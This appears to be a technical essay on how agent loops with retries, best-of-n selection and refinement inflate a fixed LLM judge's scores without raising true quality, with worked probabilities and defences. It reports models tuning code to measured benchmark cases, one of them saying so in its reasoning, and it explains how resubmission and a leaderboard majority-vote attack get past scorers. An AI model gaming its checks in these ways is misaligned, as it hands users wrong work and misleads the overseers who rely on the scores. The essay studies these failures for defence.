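# How retries, best-of-n selection and iterative refinement game a fixed LLM judge

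## How an agent comes to search against its own judge

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code runner. In many agents, one model, the generator, produces an output, and a second language model, the judge, accepts, rejects or scores it. The scaffold, an ordinary program, calls both models, stores their outputs, runs the tools and decides whether to try again. This arrangement often improves the work, but it is also a search, because each further attempt is another chance to find either a good output or a poor one that the judge approves by mistake.

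Suppose an agent has to write a report on a town's flood defences. The judge scores the draft 6 out of 10 against a rubric (a written list of criteria, here accuracy, sourcing and clarity), but the scaffold requires an 8. The judge is fixed, meaning that its model, instructions and pass mark stay the same however many times the agent tries. The loop that the builder wrote determines what happens next.

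### From a 6 to an 8

In a retry loop, the scaffold discards the failed draft and sends the generator the same request again. Language models choose words partly at random, so the next draft is different. The second draft might score 7, the third 5, and the fifth 8, which passes. The loop ends when a draft passes or the budget runs out. In the simplest version, the generator gets no information from the judge. A scaffold can also leave the failed draft in the conversation with a note that the judge rejected it. The generator then gets one bit of feedback per round, accept or reject, and can avoid repeating what failed. If the note includes the score, the generator can also tell how close the draft came to passing.

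In best-of-n selection, the scaffold asks for n drafts of the flood report, say sixteen, and keeps the one the judge scores highest. There are no rounds, and the scores never reach the generator. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the unaltered generator could have written any output that best-of-n returns. Selection changes how often each kind of output is returned.

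Of the three methods, iterative refinement passes the most information from the judge to the generator. The judge writes comments ("the section on costs cites no source"), the scaffold puts the draft, the score and the comments into the generator's next request, and the generator revises. The comments help by showing the generator what to change. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared specific comments with vague ones and with none at all. On a task that required the model to reverse the sentiment of a text, the scores were 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with vague ones and 0 with none. The differences were much smaller when the task was to make code run faster (27.5, 26.0 and 24.8). But the comments reflect what the judge rewards, so where the judge rewards the wrong thing, they steer the generator toward it.

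### Why builders separate the judge from the generator

*Self-Refine* used the same model to write an answer, criticise it under a second prompt and rewrite it under a third. The model saw all earlier drafts and criticisms, and the process ran for at most four rounds. Across seven tasks this beat a single attempt by about 20 percentage points on average, but in mathematics the gain was 0.2 points or less. Madaan and colleagues traced the failure to the criticism step, where ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When the model could learn from an outside source that its answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5%, so it could repair mistakes that it could not find on its own.

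In the same month, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave each role to a separate component. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model turns the result into written advice, which goes into a short memory for the next try. The loop repeats until the Evaluator marks the attempt correct. Depending on the task, the Evaluator was an exact match against the right answer, a hand-written rule or another language model. The Self-Reflection model can expand a bare "fail" into a paragraph about what probably went wrong, so the generator can receive more feedback than the judge sends. Reflexion solved 91% of a standard set of programming problems, where GPT-4 alone had solved 80%. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the evaluation and has no formal guarantee of success.

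Later work gave a more specific reason to use a separate judge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and computer actions. The models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own previous turn than when a user presented the same action in a fresh conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code patch containing a vulnerability that a planted instruction had induced. On ordinary patches, the chance that a working patch was rated above a broken one fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when the model rated its work in the same turn. Just telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. Much of the benefit of a separate judge therefore seems to come from the clean context, which a second copy of the same model can supply.

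Builders also have a practical reason to separate the judge from the generator. Anthropic described a scaffold in which one agent designs web pages and another opens them in a browser, scores them and writes a critique, for 5 to 15 rounds. Its engineer found that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work, and that it is far easier to tune a standalone judge to be sceptical than to make a generator critical of itself. In early runs on whole applications, the standalone judge still identified real defects and approved the work anyway, and its grading looked reasonable only after several rounds of prompt changes. Using a separate judge removes one cause of undeserved approval, but the generator then iterates against whatever errors the judge still makes.

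### Two error rates

True quality is what the builder wants the judge to measure. Nobody sees it directly, so researchers estimate it with a held-out check, such as hidden software tests or human ratings, whose results never reach the generator or the selection step. For a yes-or-no verdict, comparing the judge with such a check gives four outcomes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training, report figures for one language-model judge on a set of competition mathematics problems:

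| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | 83.8% (true-positive rate) | 16.2% |
| **Output is wrong** | 33.6% (false-positive rate) | 66.4% |

Each row adds up to 100%. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A user of the loop most wants to know what share of accepted outputs are correct, which depends on both rates and on the share of the generator's outputs that are correct. For the flood report, "correct" would mean that careful human readers also scored it 8 or above.

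The two rates depend on the outputs being judged as well as on the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without access to reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% of those from strong ones, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Rates measured on a sample of first attempts may therefore not hold for the outputs that a long loop will produce.

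### Gaming without intent or training

Gaming a judge means gaining its approval through its errors rather than through true quality, whether or not the generator intends to. Suppose the judge of the flood report gives an extra point to any draft that opens with a confident table of figures, whether or not the figures are right. If three of sixteen drafts happen to open that way, those three have a better chance of selection than their quality warrants. Over many reports, the published ones will open with confident tables more often than the drafts do. The generator's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. As Wahi observes, keeping the high scorers is enough; no part of the system has to represent the judge's weakness.

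This is a case of Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, drawn from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, score and quality correlate imperfectly, so selecting for a high score partly selects for the gap between the two. In the extremal kind, strong selection picks unusual outputs for which the correlation no longer holds. In the causal kind, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a scorer may come to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Only the adversarial kind involves a generator that actively manipulates the score.

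The clearest demonstration comes from a loop that scored programs by their measured speed rather than with a language model. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three leading models repeatedly rewrite graphics-chip programs, keeping a new version only if it was correct and ran faster on the measured settings. Of 53 final programs that beat the starting point, 16 failed to carry the gain over to a held-out setting. Two of those 16 failed only because the hardware could not run them any faster. Most of the others contained code tuned to the measured settings in ways that hurt performance on other settings. One program ran 2.1 times as fast as the original on the measured setting but at about a third of the original speed on the held-out one. The held-out case never appeared in the model's written reasoning across ten rounds.

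On another task the same model did write that it was specialising for "the benchmark case", so we can't conclude that every instance was blind. Still, nobody had prompted the models to game the scorer, and the loop would have promoted the same programs whatever the reasoning behind them. Gallego also proves that a single bit of feedback per round, whether the new version beat the old, can be enough to inflate a score without real improvement, provided the programs can recognise the scorer's test cases. However, 37 gains did carry over, so selection mostly found real improvements, along with some gamed ones.

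The same can happen in loops with a language model as judge. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found that an essay-editing loop raised the judge's scores but not the human ratings. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure favours high-scoring outputs, and a builder raises it with more samples, more rounds or richer feedback. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the judge's score still rises while true quality stalls or falls.

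### Where wrong approvals come from

A judge can pass a bad flood report because its verdict varies randomly, because it has a consistent bias, or because it lacks the information needed to detect the fault. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Random variation is the easiest to detect, by submitting the same report twice and comparing the verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two judges repeatedly with ordinary randomness allowed, and they reversed about 14% of their pairwise verdicts on average, with one judge reaching 56% on a single question. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) set the randomness to zero for four judges on a cloud service, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still flipped on identical inputs, depending on the judge. For the main judge, the rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all. Drafts near the pass mark are probably items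 of this sort, and they are the ones that a loop resubmits.

When a judge's verdicts are inconsistent, a borderline report can pass on a retry without any changes. In best-of-n, the winner tends to be a draft with a lucky score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in a loop where a model proposes four rewrites of an instruction and the scaffold keeps the one that scores best on a small set of test items. The gap between measured and true improvement was about the size that chance alone predicts. The noise there came from the small test set rather than from inconsistent verdicts, but picking the top score inflates the result in the same way. Averaging repeated verdicts helps, though some judges require little averaging. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a strong judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1%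 of 774 agent runs.

A judge can be consistent and still wrong, because a consistent bias produces the same wrong verdict every time and averaging repeated verdicts does not remove it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two whose verdicts were highly repeatable but favoured an answer because of its position in the pair, in one case by 19 percentage points over an even split. Biases can also change over time. The preference for long answers, prominent in studies from 2023, had almost vanished in all 21 judges, at least under the one rubric tested.

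The effect of a judge's bias depends on the loop. If a judge adds one point to every report, best-of-n still picks the same draft, as Wahi notes, but a retry loop with a pass mark of 8 now accepts reports that deserve 7. A bias that favours some drafts over others distorts the results of both. A faulty rubric also acts like a consistent bias, but Gupta and Joshi treat it separately from judge errors because a better judge will apply the wrong rubric more faithfully.

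Even a steady and unbiased judge fails when it lacks the information it needs. If the flood report cites a council survey that the judge cannot open, a sound citation and an invented one look the same, so the agent can satisfy the comment "cite a source" with either. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, built a task around this gap. An agent edited a sign-up page, and the judge could read every file and every change but not the number of sign-ups. Completion judges in commercial products can have similar limits. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has a mode in which a separate model checks after each turn whether the user's goal has been met. That model does not run commands or open files, so it can judge only from what the agent has put into the conversation. A stronger judge would still need access to the missing information.

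If the first draft of the flood report scores 8, the judge's ordinary error rates indicate how far to trust the score. Suppose instead that ninety-nine drafts fail and the hundredth scores 8. The report may have become good, but it may also have benefited from random variation in the judge's scoring, drifted towards one of the judge's biases, or still have faults, now in places the judge can't check. The judge, the rubric and the score are the same in both cases, but how much of what a reader could conclude from a pass on the first attempt still holds for a pass on the hundredth?

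## Retrying until the judge accepts: what the probabilities imply

Suppose first that the hundred drafts of the flood report are independent, so the generator learns nothing from the rejections. On any one task, an approved hundredth draft is then just as likely to be good as an approved first draft. A reader should still trust the hundredth approval less, because ninety-nine rejections are evidence that the task is hard, and on hard tasks most approvals are mistakes.

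### Independent attempts

On each attempt, there is probability a that the output is correct and the judge accepts it, and probability b that the output is wrong and the judge accepts it. Otherwise, with probability 1 − a − b, the judge rejects the output and the loop tries again. The loop returns a wrong output on attempt r if r − 1 rejections are followed by one wrong approval, which has probability (1 − a − b)^(r − 1) × b. Summing over every r gives the probability that the loop eventually returns a wrong output, b/(a + b). The average number of attempts is 1/(a + b). *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas. The first is also the share of wrong outputs among those the judge would accept on a single attempt, so retrying does not change that share.

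*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that limiting the loop to R attempts does not change the probability that an accepted output is wrong, which is still b/(a + b). Raising R only increases the probability that the loop accepts anything at all, which is 1 − (1 − a − b)^R.

Gupta and Joshi quote rates of 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which the judge marked a small open mathematics model's answers to the MATH-500 competition problems. The paper counts 168 wrong approvals and 81 wrong rejections out of all 500 problems, so 33.6% is b itself, not the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the same model gets 52% of these problems right. That makes a about 0.52 − 0.162 =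 0.358, and b/(a + b) about 48%.

But about 48% of the answers were wrong. By this calculation, the judge accepted roughly 70% of the wrong answers and 69% of the right ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. One accepted answer miscopied the sum in the question and then repeatedly printed empty answer boxes. A rule-based checker in the same comparison wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. Where b, the false-positive rate, really is zero, the only harm from retrying is lost time. However, zero false acceptances among some 240 wrong answers is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 1%, and at 1% a generator that is never right has a 63% chance of getting an answer accepted within 100 tries.

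Gupta and Joshi treat the two percentages as rates among wrong and right answers. Read that way, they describe a more useful judge, which accepts 33.6% of wrong outputs and 83.8% of right ones. The figures below illustrate that hypothetical judge.

| Generator is right | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Average attempts until acceptance | Tasks ending in a wrong approval, one attempt | Tasks ending in a wrong approval, up to ten attempts |
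|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 4% | 1.3 | 3% | 4% |
| 30% of the time | 48% | 2.1 | 24% | 48% |
| 2% of the time | 95% | 2.9 | 33% | 94% |
| never | 100% | 3.0 | 34% | 98% |

Retrying helps the generator that is right 30% of the time. Ten attempts raise the share of tasks that end with a correct, accepted answer from 25% to 52%. For the generator that is right 2% of the time, ten attempts raise that share only from about 2% to 5%, and in nearly all the other tasks the judge accepts a wrong answer. With a single attempt, the judge would have rejected about two thirds of those wrong answers, and the user would have known that the agent had failed. This problem is hard to notice from the average number of attempts, since even an impossible task takes only three.

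A builder can miss this by counting a task as failed whether the loop returns a wrong answer or no answer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* shows that this combined failure rate falls towards b/(a + b) as the limit on attempts rises, so more retries always look better by that measure. For the 2% generator, the rate falls from 98% to about 95%, but most of the failures change from missing answers, which the user can see, to wrong answers that the user can't recognize as failures.

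The table also uses the same judge error rates for easy and hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge working without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% to the hardest quarter. On hard tasks, *a* may therefore be smaller than in the table, and a larger share of accepted outputs may be wrong.

### What a late pass implies

A user who receives an accepted output rarely knows how good the generator is at that particular task. Suppose an agent gets half of its tasks right 90% of the time and never gets the other half right, with the same imagined judge. If the agent has one attempt per task, 33% of the outputs the judge accepts are wrong. If it has up to ten, 52% are wrong. This share rises overall, though not on any single task, because the additional approvals come mostly from tasks the agent never gets right. The judge has usually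 accepted an output for the easier tasks on the first attempt.

By the same arithmetic, a pass on the first attempt is wrong 33% of the time, on the second 59%, on the third 82% and on the fifth 98%, because nearly all the easy tasks have left the loop by then. The exact numbers depend on the invented mix of tasks, but later passes are wrong more often whenever the judge's approvals are least reliable on the tasks it keeps rejecting. Storing the attempt count with each accepted output would therefore give readers information about its reliability that the score alone does not.

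Real tasks seem to vary in this way. When Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on chains of arithmetic steps, the share of wrong answers differed sharply between steps, and a single error rate did not fit the data. They also show that if each accepted step is wrong with probability q, a chain of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. A 5% error rate per step therefore gives a 56% chance of failure over sixteen steps.

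Results are much better with a strong generator, because a generator that is nearly always right gives the judge few errors to accept. Zhao and colleagues also tested chains of sixteen mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next problem. A scaffold that passed on only the results each problem needed, and checked every answer with an accept-or-reject judge, solved every problem correctly in all 70 chains. A single call for the whole chain did so in 64 of 70. The difference can't all be credited to the check, because the two set-ups also differed in how they fed the problems to the model.

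### The ceiling on repair

Many scaffolds use the judge to find failures and send them back for repair. Suppose that every case starts as a failure and that the judge accepts a share f of them at the first check. Those cases leave the loop unrepaired, so final true success is at most 1 − f, whatever the repair method and however many rounds the scaffold allows. Xu (2026) points out in *Don't Read the Log* that this limit follows from counting alone. A simulated video-repair loop with 36 failed clips matched this limit to two decimal places.

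For the imagined judge, the ceiling is 66.4%. A loop usually ends below it, because the judge can also accept a bad repair in a later round. If each repair is an independent attempt that succeeds 30% of the time, the final success rate is 66.4% × 52%, or about 34%. Xu's simulation came so close to its ceiling because a regenerated clip was right 85% of the time.

When only some cases start as failures, the loss shrinks in proportion. If 20% are failures and the judge accepts a third of them in the first round, about 7% of all cases never reach the repairer, so a better repairer cannot recover them. The builder has to lower the false-positive rate of the first check or audit a sample of the outputs the judge has accepted.

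### Submitting the same output again

The analysis so far assumes that each attempt is a new output. An agent can also resubmit essentially the same output, either unchanged or with a few words changed. If the judge's verdicts on the same output vary, this process differs from submitting new outputs and has a worse result.

Suppose the judge accepts a certain bad draft 10% of the time and a certain good draft 90% of the time. If each is resubmitted until it is accepted, the bad draft gets through within ten submissions 65% of the time and within thirty 96% of the time, while the good draft almost always gets through. If half of all drafts are bad, the share of accepted drafts that are bad rises from 10% with one submission to 39% with ten and 49% with thirty, which is close to the share in the generator's unfiltered output. If each attempt used a new draft, the share would stay at 10%.

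With enough retries, any draft that the judge sometimes accepts will get through. Ayyagari found that setting the judge's temperature to zero does not guarantee that it will reject the same draft every time. A scaffold can store the first verdict and return it whenever the same text is resubmitted, but a trivial edit defeats an exact match. Alternatively, it can average several verdicts on each draft.

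### Requiring several approvals

A stricter scaffold returns an output only if several checks all accept it. Zhao and colleagues work out the case in which the checks err independently. Each additional check multiplies the odds that an accepted output is wrong by the false-positive rate divided by the true-positive rate, which for the imagined judge is 0.336/0.838, or 0.40. With the generator that is right 30% of the time, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls from 48% with one check to 27% with two, 13% with three and about 2% with five. On an impossible task, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is accepted falls from 98% with one check to 4% with five. Using five checks requires about eight attempts and 39 verdicts per accepted output, if the scaffold runs all five each time.

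Checks that use the same model, or closely related ones, do not err independently. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving each wrong output its own probability of acceptance. The judge rarely accepts errors that are easy to spot, but it accepts some others nearly every time. The first check removes mostly the easy ones. The errors that reach the fifth check are mainly those the judge tends to accept, so that check removes few of them.

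In Han's main example, a generator is right half the time, and a judge accepts every right output and 30% of wrong ones. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong output is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of outputs that passed five checks would be correct. With the correlation, only 95.3% are, so the failure rate among accepted outputs is about twenty times the predicted one. After ten checks, the figures are 99.9994% with independence and 98.2% with the correlation. The two calculations agree for a single check, so a builder who has run the judge only once per output would not detect the difference.

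If the judge always accepts certain errors, no number of checks removes them. If the generator is right half the time and the judge always accepts a tenth of the errors, reliability can't rise above 91%. More checks can also lower reliability when the judge repeatedly rejects some right outputs. Han gives the example of a judge that accepts, on average, 67% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Reliability peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty, because the later checks remove right outputs faster than they remove the remaining errors.

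False rejections lower the quality of the outputs that a retry loop returns. When the judge rejects more right outputs, a falls, and the wrong share of accepted outputs, b/(a + b), rises. This contradicts Han's suggestion that false rejections matter less in a retry loop because they add attempts without changing the quality of the returned outputs. The decline after five checks should therefore appear in retry loops too.

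A builder can measure the correlation with only two verdicts on each of a set of known wrong outputs, provided the errors come from the generator in use. The ceiling is much harder to measure. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per output were hardly enough to distinguish a judge that always accepts a tenth of the errors from one that accepts that same tenth 97% of the time, though fifty were enough. All of Han's tests used simulated verdicts, so the size of the effect for real judges remains unknown. Han recommends adding a different kind of check, such as a tool or another source of evidence. Switching to other models may help less than hoped, since nine leading judges together were worth only about two independent votes in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite.

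### When attempts learn from rejections

In a refinement loop the attempts are not independent, so a and b change from round to round. Feedback is supposed to raise a, but it can also raise b. Whether it does depends largely on whether the judge's errors are random or follow some feature of the output, such as its format or a keyword. In the training studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, a model can learn to produce a feature that triggers wrong approvals, but it can't learn to exploit random errors. A generator that reads its past scores can similarly pick up such a feature within a single loop.

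How much the generator can learn depends on what feedback the loop returns. If the loop ends at the first approval and otherwise reports only "rejected", a generator on its tenth attempt must have received nine rejections. A generator with no randomness would therefore submit the same fixed list of drafts to every judge, and only the stopping point would differ. If the judge also gives each rejected draft a whole-number score from 1 to 7, nine rounds have about 40 million possible histories, and the generator can respond differently to each. Gallego's proof that one bit per round can inflate a score concerned a loop that continued after either answer, so the number of possible histories doubled with every round.

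Statisticians met this problem in machine-learning competitions before agent loops existed. The organiser of a competition publishes a set of test questions and keeps the answers, or labels, secret. Teams submit lists of predicted labels, see their scores on a public leaderboard and try again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that raises the public score without learning anything about the subject. For questions with two possible answers, it works as follows:

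1. Submit many lists of random answers and note each score.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least as well as chance.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the lists kept.

A random list agrees with the secret labels on about half the questions. The lists that remain after the second step are those that, by luck, matched slightly more than half. Each has only a tiny surplus of right answers, but the majority vote adds the surpluses together. After k submissions against n labels, the combined list beats chance on the leaderboard by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 4,000 labels and 400 random lists, a rough calculation puts its score at about 57% instead of 50%.

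Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The ordinary leaderboard showed a large improvement, but the final list was still no better than coin flips on the other 8,000 labels. An agent that keeps and combines whatever has scored well does much the same thing as this attack.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is a leaderboard that hides small score differences, which are mostly luck. It stores the best score so far. When a new submission beats that score by at least a set margin, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the participant learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

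The rule works because clear improvements are rare. If scores run from 0 to 1 and each improvement must be at least 0.05, there can be about twenty at most, however many submissions a team makes. A short list of the rounds that brought an improvement, with the new scores, therefore describes everything the team has learned. There are then few enough possible histories for ordinary statistics to cover them all at once. With a suitable margin, the published best score is, with high probability, within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best. The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, whereas under the majority-vote attack the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below about (log k/n)^(1/2).

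The guarantee is loose in practice. For a thousand submissions and 4,000 labels, the first expression is about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, before multiplying by the unstated constant. The error was smaller in simulations, where Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its margin from the spread of the differences between successive submissions, and adapted the attack to it. The leaderboard's error stayed within what chance alone would produce among that many random lists.

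Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on the competition site Kaggle. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original because the teams had hardly overfitted the public labels. Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason reused tests often remain reliable is that people unknowingly follow the Ladder rule when they use a test only to check whether their latest version is well ahead of the previous best.

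A scaffold could apply the rule to an agent that rewrites a prompt or a program and sees the new version's average score on a fixed set of test cases. The scaffold should keep one shared record for all its agents, because parallel agents with separate records are in effect separate accounts held by one participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The rule helps little when the judge gives one score to a single report, because there is no set of cases to average over.

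Even with thousands of test cases, the Ladder limits only part of the gap between score and true quality. It limits the difference between the average score on these particular cases and the average the same judge would give over all possible cases. It does not limit the difference between that second average and true quality, because Blum and Hardt compare a finite sample with the population it came from and take the labels as correct. If the judge gives an extra point for a confident table of figures, it does so on new cases too. A version that adds tables then makes a clear, repeatable improvement in score, which the Ladder will publish and fresh test cases marked by the same judge would confirm. Only a held-out check by some other means, such as human readers, would reveal the judge's error.

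### Testing an agent while it runs

Scoring a single attempt repeatedly causes a similar problem. Some scaffolds score an agent after every step and stop the run if it seems to be failing. A fixed cut-off that would wrongly stop 5% of good runs at one step will stop more of them over twenty steps, because each step is another chance for an unlucky score.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a sequential test, which remains valid however often the user checks it. The builder first collects runs whose final results are known. The method uses these to estimate, for each step, how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. It stops a new run when this ratio passes a threshold. To set the threshold, it finds the highest ratio each successful calibration run reached and picks a value above nearly all of them. This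 requires at least 59 successful runs to be 95% confident of stopping no more than 5% of successful runs.

Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the alternatives Sadhuka and colleagues tested. On one dataset, it kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens (the units of text that models process). But a false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded, and the standard version puts no limit on wrong approvals. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead.

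A retry loop weakens that second guarantee. A test that approves at most 5% of failing runs can still approve at least one of ten independent failing runs 40% of the time. The guarantee also depends on new failing runs resembling those in the calibration set, and they may not if the agent has read its earlier scores and changed its behaviour.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when to accept a model's claim. A human reviewer puts the claim through a series of checks and needs, for each check, an upper limit q on the probability that a false claim passes it. A running evidence value starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q. The reviewer rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most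 δ, however the model adapts its answers. If q is a third and δ is 5%, three passes are enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 exceeds 1/δ = 20.

The guarantee covers one review of one claim, and a failed check ends that review. A scaffold can allow ten submissions and still keep the total risk at 5% if it holds each to 0.5%, which in this example means requiring five passes per submission instead of three. The harder condition to meet is that the limit q must hold for every answer the model might give, whatever it has learned from earlier checks. An average false-positive rate from a benchmark does not establish such a limit. For the judge whose false-positive rate rose to 83% with strong generators, meeting the same 5% standard would take at least seventeen passes in a row.

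## Selecting the best of n candidates: the theory of overoptimisation

In best-of-n selection, the scaffold keeps the highest-scoring of n independent candidates, and the builder chooses only n. A larger n could never lower the expected quality of the result if the judge were perfect, but with an imperfect judge it often improves quality at first and then leads to overoptimisation.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for the chance of returning a particular output y, provided that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single candidate scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores lower. All n candidates score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all n score lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. The chance that y is returned is the difference, F(y)^n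 − F⁻(y)^n.

### How far selection moves the outputs

The usual measure of optimisation pressure here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary ones. Each output has a probability under selection and a probability under the generator alone. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the first divided by the second, averaged over the outputs that selection returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a divergence of 1 nat means that selection has made the returned outputs about 2.7 times as likely, on a geometric average.

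For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 1.8 nats (2.77 − 0.94) with 16 candidates and about 3.6 nats (4.61 − 0.99) with 100. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates adds only about 2.3 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression, which earlier papers treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. In their coin-flip example, a generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and the judge prefers 1. The divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close when each output is so rare that n candidates seldom include duplicates, as with long texts. With a judge that gives only whole-number scores, the situation is more like the coin flip, because once one candidate has the top score, no later candidate can beat it.

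A small divergence can still accompany a large loss. Suppose a procedure raises the probability of a harmful output from the generator's one in a thousand to one in ten, and leaves the relative proportions of all other outputs unchanged. The divergence is only 0.37 nats, a fifth of the bound for 16 candidates, because it takes the logarithm of the hundredfold increase and gives it a weight of only a tenth. The divergence also doesn't depend on whether the outputs that became more common are good or bad.

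The number of candidates limits best-of-n more directly. An output that the generator writes with probability p appears among n candidates with probability at most np, so 16 candidates can raise the chance of selecting a one-in-a-thousand output to at most 1.6%, while a thousand candidates can raise it above 50%.

### A worked example

In the example of the report on the town's flood defences, suppose the generator writes a good draft with probability 0.2, a poor one with probability 0.799 and a worthless one with probability 0.001. The judge correctly gives good drafts 8 and poor ones 5. The worthless drafts should score 0, but they open with an impressive table of invented figures and the judge gives them 9.9.

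Best-of-n returns a good draft when the n candidates include no worthless draft and are not all poor, which has probability 0.999^n − 0.799^n.

| Candidates (n) | Returns a good draft | Returns a worthless draft | Judge's average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
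| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 9.2 | 2.9 |

The chance of selecting a good draft peaks at 24 candidates. Up to that point, adding candidates helps mainly by making it more likely that the batch contains a good draft. By then nearly every batch contains one, and further candidates mainly raise the chance of drawing a worthless draft, which is selected over every good draft in the batch.

This judge is excellent by ordinary standards. It scores 99.9% of drafts correctly and puts 99.8% of random pairs in the right order. A builder who tested it on 300 first attempts would have a 74% chance of seeing no worthless drafts.

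### Which errors cause the fall

The size of a judge's error matters less than how the error varies between candidates. A constant error, such as an extra point for every draft, doesn't change which draft is selected. The constant can even differ from task to task, because the scaffold compares only candidates for the same task.

Random noise does more damage, but in its simplest form it doesn't make quality fall either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* analyses the case where the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both quality and noise normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score, so the score exaggerates the improvement but quality keeps rising.

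Quality can fall only if bad outputs become more common near the very top of the judge's ranking. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models selection as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow separate bell curves. The averages largely decide which answer wins when there are few candidates, but the spreads decide it when there are many, because the highest of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above its average. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, the best wrong answer tends to score below the best right one when n is small and above it once n is large enough.

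The two leaders draw level at about

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of right and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w their standard deviations. If right answers average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, n* is about 7. Lower the second standard deviation to 1.5 and n* rises to about 3,000. The formula is a rough guide to where the trouble starts and does not give the best n exactly, but it shows how much depends on a few wrong answers with very high scores.

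Yano and colleagues examined real scores from six reward models, which are trained on comparisons between outputs to score each one. The data covered 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics and programming, with 10,000 answers for each pair. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The conditions for a rise and then a fall therefore seem common, at least for reward models of this kind.

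### The curve in experiments

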